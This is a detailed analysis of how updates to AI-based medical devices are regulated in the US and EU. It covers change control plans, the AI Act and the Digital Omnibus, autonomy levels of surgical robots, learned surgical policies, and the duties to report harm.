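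Team-NB, an association of European notified bodies, published a questionnaire for reviewing AI devices as a position paper in 2024. Team-NB reported that makers found it difficult to prove conformity for devices that learn in the field. Notified bodies don't consider such a device certifiable unless its maker takes steps to keep it operating safely within the limits validated in its technical documentation.

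That exception allows limited adaptation. Suppose an intensive-care alarm adjusts its threshold to suit each ward, but only between 0.4 and 0.6. The maker can test the alarm and show that it performs acceptably across this range. The notified body can then assess the whole range, so an adjustment within it is part of the certified design.

A neural network that retrains all its weights every night has no comparable range, and its maker can't test every model it might become. The maker could add an automatic acceptance test, but the notified body would have to approve the test without seeing the models that later pass it. The FDA does this when it authorises a change control plan, but the EU device regulation doesn't expressly provide for it.

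Team-NB's position is not law, and a notified body could take a different view. But makers of devices above class I need a notified body's certificate to sell them, so the position probably keeps most continuously learning models off the European market.

### Substantial modification under the AI Act

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, applies to many sectors, including medicine. An AI system that is a medical device, or a safety component of one, is "high-risk" if a notified body must assess the device. That covers nearly all AI software in class IIa or above. The Act calls the maker a "provider" and sets requirements for matters such as training data, accuracy, record-keeping and human oversight.

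Article 3(23) defines a substantial modification. A change made after the system goes on sale is substantial if it meets both of these conditions:

- The provider did not foresee or plan the change in the initial conformity assessment.
- The change affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements, or alters the intended purpose for which it was assessed.

Under Article 43(4), a substantially modified system needs a new conformity assessment. It exempts changes that the provider planned and described in the technical documentation for the initial assessment. That documentation must also cover the technical measures that will keep the system compliant as it changes. Article 13 requires the provider to list the planned changes in the instructions for use, whereas the FDA advises makers to leave planned updates out of the labelling until they release them.

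A locked model that engineers retrain once a year should not need a new assessment if the retraining was planned in the initial one. The definition in Article 3(23) excludes any change planned in that assessment, regardless of how the model learns. The exemption in Article 43(4) mentions only systems that "continue to learn" after sale, but reading it to exclude locked models would be odd, because it would treat them more strictly even though they are easier to control. The EU's courts haven't ruled on the question because the relevant duties haven't started.

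The Act is much less specific than the FDA about what a plan must contain. It requires a detailed description of the changes and of the measures to keep the system compliant, but it doesn't mention acceptance criteria, sequestered test data or a comparison with earlier versions. A notified body would probably ask for these anyway, because it can't easily judge whether a future model will comply without knowing how the maker will test it.

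### Feedback loops

When a system keeps learning, its biased outputs can influence the data it later learns from. Article 15(4) requires the provider to eliminate or reduce this risk as far as possible and to take measures against any feedback loops that remain.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 chest X-rays show a collapsed lung. The model flags 88 of them, and radiologists confirm all 88. They read the unflagged scans less carefully and find only six of the 12 cases the model missed. The hospital's records now show 94 patients with collapsed lungs and wrongly list the other six as healthy. If the model retrains on these records, it learns to repeat some of its own mistakes. Testing the model on the same records would also overstate its sensitivity.

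A maker could reduce the problem by having some radiologists read a random sample of scans without seeing the model's output. This would cost more, and it might delay the flagging of urgent cases in that sample unless the radiologists read the scans after the patients had received care.

The same loop can affect a locked model if its maker collects hospital records and retrains on them manually. Article 15(4) doesn't mention this case, but Article 10 requires providers to examine their data for bias, especially where a system's outputs influence its future inputs.

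### Joint guidance and the legal basis for a plan

In June 2025 the MDCG and the AI Board, a body of national representatives that helps coordinate the AI Act, published joint guidance (MDCG 2025-6, also numbered AIB 2025-1) on how the two laws interact. Under the guidance, both laws apply to a high-risk medical device. The maker can add the AI Act's requirements to its existing quality system and keep one set of technical documentation, and the notified body checks compliance with both laws in one assessment.

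The guidance follows Article 43(4) of the AI Act, so a planned change that the notified body assessed at the outset is not a substantial modification. This gives a European change control plan a legal basis under the AI Act and can spare the maker a new assessment under that law, but the device regulation has no matching exemption. The guidance can't create one, because MDCG documents are not legally binding.

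A maker could argue that the device regulation already allows plans for future changes. Annex IX requires notified bodies to assess "planned changes", and a notified body might approve several future versions together if the maker defined them tightly enough. The FDA similarly accepted Caption Guidance's plan before Congress explicitly authorized such plans.

The comparison has limits, though. The FDA is a public agency that can write special controls for a new type of device, whereas a notified body can only apply the regulation. Section 4.10 also requires the notified body to assess the change itself, and a model that its maker hasn't yet trained has no results to assess. A maker that relied on this argument would depend on its notified body's interpretation, and a national authority could later disagree.

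### What the Digital Omnibus changed

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the AI Act's high-risk duties because the necessary technical standards and many of the national supervisory authorities were not ready on time. Parliament approved the proposal by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions (*Text adopted by Parliament, 1st reading/single reading*, 2026). It became law as *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, and entered into force on 27 July 2026.

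The high-risk duties for AI in medical devices now apply from 2 August 2028, a year later than in the original Act. The Omnibus did not change the rules on substantial modification (Article 3(23)), planned changes (Article 43(4)) or feedback loops (Article 15(4)).

The most contested question for device makers was whether the AI Act should apply directly to their products. Annex I of the Act lists product laws in two sections. Section A products must comply with both the AI Act and their own product law. For Section B products, only a few articles of the AI Act apply directly, and the EU writes AI requirements into the product law instead. Medical Device Network reported that on 26 March 2026 the Parliament voted by a large majority to move medical devices to Section B. The Council, which represents national governments, wanted to keep both sets of requirements. Its position prevailed, according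 to the industry association MedTech Europe, and the final law moved only machinery to Section B.

As a concession, the European Union gave the Commission until 2 August 2027 to adopt rules that limit duties overlapping with device law. The Commission can limit a duty where device law already gives equal or better protection and the overall level of protection does not fall. This power covers Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25 of the AI Act, so the Commission could limit Article 15's duty to address feedback loops, but not Article 43's rule on substantial modification.

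The Omnibus also clarifies that a notified body designated under device law can check the AI Act's requirements if its designation process covered certain criteria from the Act, such as independence and technical competence. It must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. The amended Article 43(3) applies only parts of the AI Act's assessment procedure to devices. These parts let the notified body examine training and test data and, if other methods are not enough, the model itself. The article leaves out the AI Act's procedure for approving later changes, so makers will probably use the device regulation's procedure for updates.

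Devices already on sale get more generous treatment. Under the amended Article 111(2), the AI Act applies to a high-risk system that was on the market before the start date only if its design changes significantly after that date. One unit sold before the start date is enough to cover later units of the same type and model. A maker that lawfully sells one copy of its X-ray software in July 2028 can therefore keep selling that model without meeting the Act's high-risk requirements. Systems intended for public authorities, which might include some public hospitals, must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not their design changes.

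This gives makers another reason not to update. If retraining counts as a significant change of design, a maker that retrains an older model in September 2028 must bring the whole device into line with the AI Act, which it could avoid by leaving the model alone. The Omnibus does not define "significant". One sentence in its recitals exempts a system as long as its design "remains unchanged", but another applies the Act only after a "significant change". Makers may therefore release a large update in July 2028 and very few afterwards.

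### The proposed revision of the device regulation

On 16 December 2025, the Commission published a separate proposal to revise the device regulation. An evaluation had found that the existing rules caused unnecessary costs, bottlenecks, uncertainty for companies and delays for patients (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026).

According to the law firm Baker McKenzie (2025), the proposal would require notified bodies to sort changes into three groups: those a maker can make without notifying them first, those that need prior notice but not approval, and those that need prior approval. Where appropriate, the maker and the notified body should also agree on a change control plan. The law firm Bristows says this plan would let the maker carry out pre-approved changes to the device or its quality system. RAPS quotes Alkhayat of the European Commission as saying that the Commission included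 these plans to make changes easier. They would cover software updates, including updates to AI.

The FDA reviews every US plan, whereas in Europe several dozen notified bodies could each agree plans with the makers that pay them. These bodies might set different standards for the same update, and makers could favour the less demanding bodies. National authorities limit this risk by supervising notified bodies, and common guidance on acceptance criteria would probably limit it further.

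The same proposal, the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), would also change how the AI Act applies by amending its Annex I. According to the law firm Gleiss Lutz, the Commission wanted to move devices to Section B of that annex, and would then have to take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it adopted detailed device rules. Gleiss Lutz concluded from the Omnibus deal in May 2026 that this move would not happen. But the question is still open, because another law firm, Taylor Wessing, expects the revision of the device regulation to be the main forum for fitting the two laws together, and MedTech Europe is now directing its lobbying there.

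Moving devices to Section B would remove the AI Act's exemption for planned changes, because Article 43(4), which contains it, does not apply to Section B products. That might not matter if the revised device regulation provided for change control plans. If lawmakers moved devices but dropped the provision for these plans, makers would lose EU law's only express exemption for planned changes.

On 3 December 2026 the Parliament's public health committee voted on the revision. RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* reports that the committee kept most of the Commission's proposal, so the provision for plans probably survived. TÜV-Verband, a German association of testing companies, warned that exemptions from the AI Act and fewer independent checks could create new risks for patients. Some TÜV companies are notified bodies and earn fees from these checks,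 but they also see more technical files from makers than most critics do.

The revision is not yet law because the Parliament and the Council still have to agree on a text. A July headline in Deutsches Ärzteblatt, *Neufassung der EU-Medizinprodukteverordnung* (2026), suggested that their negotiations could start at the end of the year.

| Rule | Status on 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Notified bodies approve changes under Annexes VII and IX of the device regulation | In force |
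| The AI Act's high-risk duties apply to medical devices | Adopted, starting on 2 August 2028 |
| The Commission limits duties that overlap with device law | Required by 2 August 2027 |
| Medical devices move to Section B of the AI Act's Annex I | Left out of the Omnibus, but part of the Commission's device proposal |
| Makers and notified bodies agree change control plans | Proposed |

### International principles for change control plans

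Regulators from several countries have meanwhile agreed on the basic contents of a plan. IMDRF's *Essential Principles and Content of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2026), also called N90, is the final text of the International Medical Device Regulators Forum, whose members include the United States and the EU. The forum published it in August 2026. It covers all software that counts as a medical device, with or without AI, and sets out five principles:

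1. **Focused and bounded.** The plan describes specific changes that stay within the original intended purpose.
2. **Risk-based.** The maker designs and carries out the plan as part of its existing risk management.
3. **Evidence-based.** The maker gathers evidence throughout the product's life that it remains safe and effective and that its benefits outweigh its risks.
4. **Transparent.** Users know how the software performs before and after a change, and regulators receive enough information to judge the plan.
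5. **Total product lifecycle.** The maker keeps taking account of new data and users' experience, and keeps managing risk, for as long as the product exists.

These principles are broad enough that a vague plan could appear to satisfy them. The IMDRF is more demanding about the plan's contents, which closely follow the three parts of a US plan. Acceptance criteria should be quantitative, statistically sound, appropriate to the risk and clinically meaningful. Under this standard, Fibresolve's maker would have to justify its ten-point margin on both clinical and statistical grounds. Makers should also monitor the combined effect of successive changes.

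Plans can include automatic and local updates, although some countries may not allow local ones. A maker that changes the plan itself will probably need a new authorisation, but some regulators may accept minor changes without one. The IMDRF says companies worried that a plan will delay their launch can submit it with the first change to the device instead of with the original application.

N90 is not law and does not define which changes a plan can include. Not every country accepts plans, and those that do may disagree about which changes would otherwise need a submission. The same update could therefore belong in a plan in one country and need no permission in another. Some regulators also rely on decisions made abroad, and they will have to decide whether accepting a foreign authorisation means accepting every future update under its plan.

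A notified body in the EU could use N90 as a template when reviewing a planned change, but N90 can't substitute for the provision missing from the device regulation. It may influence European plans if the Commission's proposal becomes law.

### One retrained model in both systems

Suppose a maker sells its chest X-ray software in Boston and Lyon. The FDA has cleared it through 510(k), and a European notified body has certified it as a class IIb device. The original model has a sensitivity of 88% and a specificity of 90%. The maker retrains it on new X-rays from the same types of machine, which raises sensitivity to 92% without changing the specificity or the intended use. These figures are invented.

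In the United States, a maker without a plan probably needs a new 510(k) and could wait about five months for clearance. A maker with an authorised plan that lists the retraining can release the update once it has followed the modification protocol and met every acceptance criterion.

The US plan has no legal effect in Europe. The maker assesses the change under its quality system and checks its contract with the notified body. The contract probably requires approval because the retrained model changes the approved design's performance. The maker submits its test results and revised technical documentation, and perhaps an updated clinical evaluation. It can reuse the US results if they are relevant to European patients and hospitals. The device regulation also requires a new device identifier when a modified algorithm changes the software's original performance.

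If the notified body approves the update, the maker can supply the same version in Lyon and Boston. Until then, it must either keep two versions in use or delay the US release. If the software were an older class I product sold under Article 120, the maker could keep selling the original in Europe until the end of 2028, but it would probably need a certificate under the new regulation before selling the retrained version there.

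From August 2028, the AI Act adds another step. If the software was already on sale in Europe by then and the retraining counts as a significant change of design, the maker must make the device comply with the Act. If the software first went on sale after that date and the maker described the retraining in the initial assessment, the update is not a substantial modification. The maker still needs any approval that device law requires.

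| Situation | Who makes the final decision before release? | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| US without a plan | The FDA | Test results for the finished model |
| US with an authorised plan | The maker | Its own results, judged by criteria the FDA accepted |
| EU now | The notified body, if the change needs approval | Test results for the finished model |
| EU from August 2028, with the change planned under the AI Act | The notified body, if device law requires approval | Test results for the finished model |
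| EU under the proposed revision, with an agreed plan | Probably the maker | Its own results, judged by criteria the notified body accepted |

A mixed result can also lead to different decisions in the US and Europe. Suppose the retrained model's sensitivity rises to 95% but its specificity falls to 87%, and the US plan allows specificity to fall by no more than one point. The maker would have to submit a new 510(k) before releasing this version, even if most radiologists would welcome it. The European notified body has no such limit, so it can weigh the extra collapsed lungs the model finds against the extra false alarms.

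This gives the notified body more freedom to approve a useful model, but also to excuse a loss in performance after seeing the results. The US maker has to accept a limit before it knows how the model will perform, and the FDA may never look at the results of an update that meets it. In Europe, an outside reviewer can examine the new model before patients depend on it, but they may have to wait months for an improvement that US hospitals already have.

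## Surgical robots that perform steps themselves

*Regulating Digital Surgery to Balance Safety and Innovation*, a draft paper by Guzman, Marwaha and colleagues hosted by the surgeons' society SAGES, argues that surgical AI needs stricter rules than diagnostic AI because doctors can often catch bad diagnostic advice, while a surgical error such as wrongly cutting a bile duct injures the patient immediately. A radiologist who disagrees with an updated X-ray model can ignore it, but a surgeon may not have time to stop an updated robot before it cuts. This risk depends partly on how much the robot decides and does by itself.

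### Levels of autonomy

According to *Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation*, an international technical report describes a medical machine's autonomy by four functions: generating options, selecting one, executing it and monitoring the result. Researchers have based six levels of autonomy on these functions. *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots* (Lee, Baker and colleagues, 2024) defines the levels as follows and counts the US robots at each.

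| Level | What the robot does | What the surgeon does | Robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: no autonomy | There is no robot | Everything | Excluded |
| 1: robot assistance | Steadies, guides or carries out the surgeon's movements | Controls every movement | 42 |
| 2: task autonomy | Performs a preprogrammed action | Selects the action and supplies the settings | 4 |
| 3: conditional autonomy | Proposes plans for the patient and carries out the approved one | Chooses or revises the plan | 3 |
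| 4: high-level autonomy | Selects the best plan, carries it out and makes minor changes on the way | Approves the plan and supervises | 0 |
| 5: full autonomy | Plans and performs the whole operation without approval | Can intervene | 0 |

The team searched the FDA's database of device identifiers and its 510(k) and De Novo decisions since January 2015. They screened 37,981 records, most recently in December 2023, and found 49 distinct robots. They excluded radiotherapy robots and navigation systems with no computer-controlled moving parts, and graded each robot by its most autonomous function. One researcher screened the records, and so few robots are at levels 2 and 3 that a single mistake would noticeably change those levels' shares.

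The FDA cleared 44 of the 49 robots through 510(k) and authorized the other five through De Novo. Only 19 had clinical test data, including all three at level 3 but 13 of the 42 at level 1.

Machine learning was rare. Only two makers had told the FDA that their robots used it, for tasks such as moving a camera, taking measurements and matching the patient's position to earlier scans. Three more advertised it on their websites, but the FDA's summaries did not mention it. The FDA first cleared the level 3 robots in 2011 and 2015, and none of their FDA summaries mentioned machine learning, so recent advances in AI do not explain why they reached level 3.

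The FDA has authorised more robots since the review. Guzman and colleagues name Versius and MIRA, whose instruments the surgeon controls, and Maestro, which can move its own camera. The first two would be level 1 under the review's definitions, and Maestro would probably be level 2. This is not a full list.

Other researchers grade the same machines differently, so a level means little unless its scale is named. *Surgery 4.0* puts bone-milling robots at level 4 because they remove the bone themselves once the surgeon has approved a plan. Lee and colleagues put them at level 3 because the surgeon can choose or revise the plan.

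### Steered, pre-planned and learned movements

On a steered robot, such as the widely used da Vinci, the surgeon controls every movement by hand. Reports often leave this unclear. For example, surgeons controlled the humanoid robots used in two pig surgeries, as Cockerill reported in *World First* (2026), but the headline of ABC News' *Humanoid robots make history, perform 2 surgeries in pigs for 1st time* (2026) suggests that the robots acted alone.

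Other robots make cuts that the surgeon approved beforehand. TSolution One designs a plan from the patient's anatomy, then mills the bone for a knee or hip implant while the surgeon watches. AquaBeam removes prostate tissue with a waterjet, following a treatment map. Engineers can inspect these plans before the operation and measure how closely the machine follows them.

A learned policy is a model that converts camera images into movements. Nobody can inspect the robot's path in advance, because each movement depends on what the camera has just recorded. Retraining the policy can alter any of its movements, including ones its maker did not mean to change.

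Researchers sometimes confuse pre-planned and learned robots too. *Artificial Intelligence in Oncologic Thoracic Surgery* says the 6% of FDA-cleared robots at level 3 can perform tasks such as suturing by themselves. Those three robots actually mill bone, take prostate biopsies and harvest hair follicles.

### Maestro's camera

Moon Surgical's Maestro combines a learned model with ordinary motor control. Its two motorised arms hold surgical instruments and the laparoscope, the camera used in keyhole surgery. The surgeon moves an instrument by hand, and the arm keeps it in place when the surgeon lets go. The optional ScoPilot feature uses a locked model to find instruments in the video. When the surgeon selects one, the arm moves the camera to follow that instrument's tip, within limits on speed, acceleration and torque.

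The FDA cleared Maestro in June 2024, before it had this feature, as a class I accessory to an operating table. In March 2025 the FDA cleared the version with ScoPilot as a class II endoscope accessory. One of its predicates, Autolap, could already use older image-processing software to follow an instrument. Maestro's stated intended use, holding and positioning laparoscopes and instruments, stayed the same even though the robot had become more autonomous.

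Moon Surgical tested the model on separate videos that included brands of instrument absent from its training data. It also ran tests with users and on cadavers. The March clearance did not include a change control plan, but the company applied for one 17 days later, and the FDA authorised it on 27 June 2025. The plan covers two updates:

- retraining the model on new data, so that it detects the types of instrument it already supports more accurately and recognises more brands
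- adding cautery hooks, which use heat to cut tissue or stop bleeding.

Each update must pass the same tests as the existing instrument types, with equivalent performance measures. The public summary doesn't include the scores needed to pass. Moon Surgical promises users a release note and a new manual, and one of its employees will install the new version.

Both updates change what the model recognises. The plan lists no change to how the arm moves, so Moon Surgical would have to assess such a change under the ordinary rules. But a recognition error can still make the arm move wrongly. If a retrained model mistook a grasper for the cautery hook, the camera could follow the grasper and leave the hot tip out of view. The surgeon could take back control of the camera, but only after noticing the mistake.

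### How added autonomy changes the FDA's review

According to Lee and colleagues, the FDA has preferred the term "robotically-assisted surgical devices" since 2015 to stress that a surgeon directly and continuously controls the instruments. That description no longer fits every product. In an August 2026 presentation, Agler, deputy director of the FDA office that reviews surgical devices, described Maestro as "autonomously moving the camera".

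Agler warned makers that adding autonomy can change a device's class, so a class II product may then need premarket approval. Later updates would also face a stricter rule than they do after 510(k) clearance. Agler did not say how much autonomy would move a robot into the higher class, and advised companies to consult the FDA early.

Lee and colleagues say the stricter route takes more time and money, which could keep small companies out and slow progress in specialties with few customers. But they worry that under 510(k), a series of modest changes from one predicate to the next could lead to a much more complex robot.

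One of the risks on Agler's list is that a robot may carry out an error before the user can interrupt it. *EndoRSI* (Ng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows how fast this can happen. A learned model steered a motorised endoscope, and an added rule pushed it forward once it seemed to be lined up with an opening. The combination looked sound on recorded data, but in a laboratory model of the task, the endoscope lunged forward in all 16 trials, and a person had to press the emergency stop each time. The median time to the first lunge was 0.15 seconds, faster than most people can react to something they see.

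Supervision can also weaken over time. Agler notes that users may defer to a machine even when it is wrong, or lose track of the patient's condition because they have less to do. Autonomy may also make movements more consistent and tire the surgeon less, so a reviewer has to weigh these benefits against the risks.

To mitigate the risks, the FDA suggests bench tests, animal and clinical studies, tests of precision and accuracy, algorithm validation, and human-factors tests, which examine how people use the device. A bench test can measure whether the arm stops within a set distance, but human-factors tests are needed to show whether a surgeon still notices a problem after watching 20 uneventful operations.

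### Binding conditions for MIRA

The FDA can attach lasting obligations to a robot through special controls. It did so in February 2024 for MIRA, a miniature robot that surgeons steer inside the abdomen to free the colon from surrounding tissue. Innolitics' *MIRA Surgical System* reproduces the order. Among other duties, the maker, Virtual Incision, must:

- provide clinical data, and animal tests that cover every relevant surgical task and examine the tissue afterwards
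- supply the robot only to hospitals that run its training programme and ensure that users complete it
- state in the labelling that the robot's safety and effectiveness have no evaluation for cancer outcomes such as survival
- report complaints and harmful events to the FDA every year, with a list of the changes it made without a new 510(k) and its reasons for them.

The last duty matters most for updates, because without it the FDA might learn of these changes only by inspecting the company. The duty lasts until the FDA ends the requirement.

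Virtual Incision must also run a post-market study of MIRA. The study must include patient groups that were scarce in the original trial and confirm that MIRA performs no worse than it did in that trial. The measures include how often surgeons have to abandon keyhole surgery and open the abdomen. The company had 30 days to submit a study protocol. After the FDA approves the protocol, the company has 12 months to enrol the first patient, 24 months to enrol 20% of the patients, 36 months to enrol half and 48 months to enrol all of them. If it misses a deadline, it must report on enrolment every six months.

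Virtual Incision may well update MIRA's software during the four-year study. If it does, it will have to analyse the results for each version separately to show that the latest one performs as well as the first.

MIRA does not operate by itself, but it must still meet these conditions. Guzman and colleagues place it in a higher risk tier than Maestro, which seems reasonable because MIRA's instruments cut and burn tissue, while Maestro's autonomous feature only moves a camera. A robot's risk depends on the procedure as well as its level of autonomy. The special controls also apply to later robots of the same type, so a competitor can't avoid them by using MIRA as its predicate.

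### Learned policies in the laboratory

*SRT-H* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-known experiment with a learned surgical policy. Without human intervention, a da Vinci robot successfully clipped and cut the duct and artery of all eight pig gallbladders in the test, none of which it had encountered in training. The organs had already been removed from the animals. Axel Krieger, one of the researchers, told Science Friday that gallbladder surgery has about three large parts and that the team focused on the clipping and cutting.

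SRT-H uses two models. The first, a planner, processes recent camera images every three seconds and gives an instruction in words, such as to place a clip. If something has gone wrong, it gives a correction instead, such as "move the left gripper closer to me". The second model turns the instruction and the images into about two seconds of movement. *SRT-H* (2025), the project page, reports that the models were trained on about 18,000 short demonstrations. In some of these, a person deliberately put the robot in a bad position and then showed it how to recover.

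Recovering from errors matters because even a small chance of failure at each step adds up. The task has 17 steps, and if each independently succeeded 99% of the time, the robot would finish only 84% of operations. SRT-H corrected itself about six times per operation, according to ZME Science.

*Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips* explains that people still loaded clips and changed tools when the robot paused. In a preliminary comparison, the robot was 41% slower than an expert surgeon, though it moved more smoothly. The organs were on a bench, so they didn't bleed or move with breathing. Eight successes are also limited evidence of reliability, because a robot that succeeds only 69% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of eight in a row.

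In *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution*, Yee, Oh and colleagues (2026) trained a policy to remove the appendix and tested it on live rabbits. The training data were 849 demonstrations on four rabbits, recorded by sensors attached to surgeons' hand-held instruments. The policy completed the task in three of four other rabbits, including the final cut with an electrically heated instrument, and controlled the robot for 15 to 34 seconds each time. In the fourth rabbit, a safety limit stopped one arm at the handover, before the policy could act, and the surgeon finished by hand. All four test rabbits survived the week of observation.

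This robot depended more on the surgeon than SRT-H did. The surgeon placed the instruments and pressed a key to signal the current phase of the operation to the policy. The team had built a model to recognise the phase from video, but with the endoscope used on the live rabbits, its output matched the surgeon's choice only 24.6% of the time.

Ng and colleagues automated part of the updating. After the failed trials with the lunging endoscope, an AI coding agent developed a new policy and revised it over several generations, using results from the physical robot. The endoscope entered the opening in 2 of 21 attempts with the first generation, then 8, 14 and finally 17. Instructions and control settings changed along with the model, so retraining alone may not explain the gain. In the second round of tests, the final version succeeded in 16 of 21 attempts on pig tissue, while an experienced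 operator and a novice each succeeded in all 21.

People had to authorise every policy before it ran on the robot. These updates would therefore be manual by the FDA's definition, even though an AI system wrote them. If a maker adopted this method, physical testing would probably limit the pace of updates more than engineering would.

### What an updated policy would have to pass

A maker can't judge a retrained policy's safety by how closely it imitates recorded surgeons. Yee and colleagues compared 31 designs in a physics simulator. As they allowed retraining to alter more of the image-reading network, the average error on recorded movements fell from 0.152 to 0.142, but the share of runs in which the robot pushed dangerously against the entry port or its surroundings rose from 6% to 69%.

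Changes outside the model can do as much harm as changes to the model itself. When the team made the robot replan after every movement instead of every third one, the share of dangerous runs rose from 19% to 69%, although the model was the same. The failure of the phase-recognition model suggests that a new endoscope also needs its own test, even if the change looks minor.

After an update to the robot's control policy, testers would have to repeat whole procedures on the physical robot with each supported camera and instrument. They would also have to start the robot from bad positions to check that it still recovers, interrupt it to check that it stops, and hand control back and forth with a surgeon. They would need to measure force and tissue damage as well as completion, because a robot can finish the task and still injure the patient.

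Two versions of a surgical robot are hard to compare because they can't both cut the same duct, whereas a maker can run two versions of an X-ray model on the same scan. Kim and colleagues faced this problem when they compared SRT-H with a surgeon, so they had to alter the instruments to make the motions without clipping or cutting. If each version were tested on separate tissue, with a 90% success rate and a five-point margin, the maker would need about 445 procedures per version. Rare injuries require even larger tests, because the maker would need about 3,000 operations without a serious error to be 95% confident that such errors occur in fewer than one operation in 1,000.

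Simulation could reduce the burden of real-world testing. In *Cosmos-Surg-dVRK* (2025), Zbinden, Nelson and colleagues trained a video model to predict what the camera would record after each robot movement, then ran surgical control policies inside it. For suturing on a practice pad, success rates in the simulator correlated strongly with those on a real robot. Results for pig gallbladders were promising but preliminary, and the researchers regard real-world tests as essential for final validation. A simulator trained on older policies may be least reliable when a new policy does something unfamiliar.

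Current US rules don't settle whether a maker could retrain a policy like this under a change control plan, or which physical tests could replace a new FDA review. None of the worked examples in the FDA's guidance is a surgical robot. Maestro's plan offers little precedent because it covers only instrument recognition. Guzman and colleagues want change control plans for many moderate- and high-risk surgical products, but note that the field lacks standard performance measures tied to patients' outcomes. Without those measures, a maker and the FDA would struggle to agree on a passing score. The agenda for the Society of Robotic Surgery's *Medical Device Regulation* (2026) meeting in July listed acceptable change control plans and the validation of continuously learning robots.

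### Whether a highly autonomous robot practises medicine

The FDA regulates medical devices, while the medical profession and the states that license doctors mostly oversee the practice of medicine. Lee and colleagues report a concern that robots at levels 4 and 5 would count as practising medicine because they make decisions independently. A level 5 robot would choose a surgical plan and carry it out without a surgeon's approval, which is currently a licensed doctor's responsibility. On this view, the FDA can judge whether the robot cuts accurately, but medical societies would have to help judge whether it makes good surgical decisions.

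The legal definition of a device makes no exception for machines that decide how to treat a disease, which supports regulating even autonomous surgical robots as devices. Agler's examples of autonomous devices include insulin pumps that adjust the dose and heart implants that detect and correct abnormal rhythms. The FDA regulates both as devices, although no doctor approves each dose or shock. Some writers cited by Lee and colleagues expect the agency to put level 4 and 5 robots in class III, which would also keep them under device law.

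The comparison with insulin pumps is limited, because a doctor has already diagnosed the pump user and chosen the treatment. The dispute is mainly about who makes that choice, which can't be determined from a robot's autonomy level. On the scale in *Surgery 4.0*, bone-milling robots have worked at level 4 for years, but a surgeon still decides that the patient needs the operation and approves the plan.

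Both kinds of oversight could apply, with the FDA authorising the robot and states and hospitals deciding whether a surgeon must be in the room. However, software updates would complicate any approval modelled on a medical licence. Licensing is based on the assumption that a doctor who could operate safely last month can still do so today. Retraining may suddenly cause a robot to lose a skill, so its licence would have to apply to one version of the software.

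## Reporting harm from AI and surgical devices

If retraining makes a surgical robot worse at a task, the first sign may be an injured patient. Regulators depend on makers and hospitals to report such injuries. In the United States, the reports go into MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience), the FDA's public database of deaths, injuries and malfunctions that may involve a medical device. Reports usually describe single events, but a harmful update may cause a few more errors in every hundred patients, which no one could detect from a single report.

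### US reporting duties

In the US, *Medical Device Reporting* (21 CFR Part 803, 2021) requires a maker to report to the FDA if it has information reasonably suggesting that its device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. An injury is serious if it threatens life, does permanent damage or needs treatment to prevent permanent damage. The maker must also report a malfunction that hurt nobody if a recurrence would be likely to cause death or serious injury.

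A malfunction is a failure to meet the device's performance specifications or otherwise perform as intended. The specifications include every claim in the labelling.

Hospitals, nursing homes and outpatient centres must report deaths and serious injuries, but not malfunctions. Doctors' offices don't have to report any of these. Doctors and patients can also report voluntarily.

The duty to report still applies when a surgeon makes a mistake, because the rules count user error among the ways a device can contribute to harm. A manufacturer or hospital does not have to report an event if a qualified person, such as a doctor or biomedical engineer, reasonably concludes that the device did not contribute to the harm, but it must keep that person's reasoning on file.

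### EU reporting duties

Article 87 of the EU device regulation requires the maker to report serious incidents to a national authority. A serious incident is a malfunction, a decline in performance or a similar problem that led, or might have led, to death, a serious deterioration in health or a serious threat to public health. The incident can lead to harm indirectly, which matters for diagnostic AI because it usually harms a patient only through a clinician's decision. A maker that is unsure whether an incident qualifies must still report it.

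The regulation does not require hospitals to report harm, but EU states must encourage health professionals and patients to report it. Some states require reporting under their own laws.

Article 88 also requires makers to report a statistically significant increase in non-serious incidents or expected side effects if the increase could significantly change the balance of benefit and risk. This duty suits AI better because, in principle, it covers an update that causes many small errors, although the maker must count those errors to detect the increase.

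The AI Act has its own reporting rule, Article 73, but it requires makers of devices covered by the device regulation to report only breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights. For example, a hospital triage model might unlawfully give patients of one ethnic group lower priority. The maker would report the discrimination under the AI Act and any serious injury under the device regulation. The Article 73 duty will matter mainly from August 2028, when the Act's high-risk rules start to apply to devices.

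| Who reports | What | To whom | Deadline after learning of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| US hospital | Death | FDA and maker | 10 working days |
| US hospital | Serious injury | Maker, or FDA if the maker is unknown | 10 working days |
| US importer | Death or serious injury | FDA and maker | 30 days |
| US importer | Malfunction likely to cause serious harm if repeated | Maker | 30 days |
| US maker | Death, serious injury or such a malfunction | FDA | 30 days |
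| US maker | Event that needs action to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to public health, or that the FDA has asked about in writing | FDA | 5 working days |
| EU maker | Serious threat to public health | National authority | 2 days |
| EU maker | Death or unanticipated serious deterioration in health | National authority | 10 days |
| EU maker | Other serious incident | National authority | 15 days |
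| EU maker, under the AI Act | Breach of fundamental-rights law | National authority | 15 days, or 2 if the infringement is widespread |

### From the operating room to the database

Suppose a US hospital uses a navigation system for sinus surgery. The system tracks the surgeon's instrument and shows its position on a scan of the patient's head. The maker retrains the model that matches the scan to the patient's face and releases it as an update. In one operation, the new version shows the instrument 4 mm from its true position, and the surgeon damages an artery.

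The surgeon first has to suspect the device. Damage to an artery is a known risk of sinus surgery, so the surgeon may treat it as an ordinary complication. If the surgeon notices the mismatch in time and finishes by eye, nobody is hurt and the hospital has no duty to report. The maker would have to report the malfunction within 30 days of any of its employees learning of it, which could include a sales representative in the operating room.

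The injury may also appear later. If the patient has a stroke after going home, another hospital may treat it, and its doctors may not know which navigation system the surgeon used.

The hospital then has to identify the software. The new version should have its own device identifier, but staff could copy an old one from their records or give only the product's name. The machine may also have received another update by the time the maker asks which version was running.

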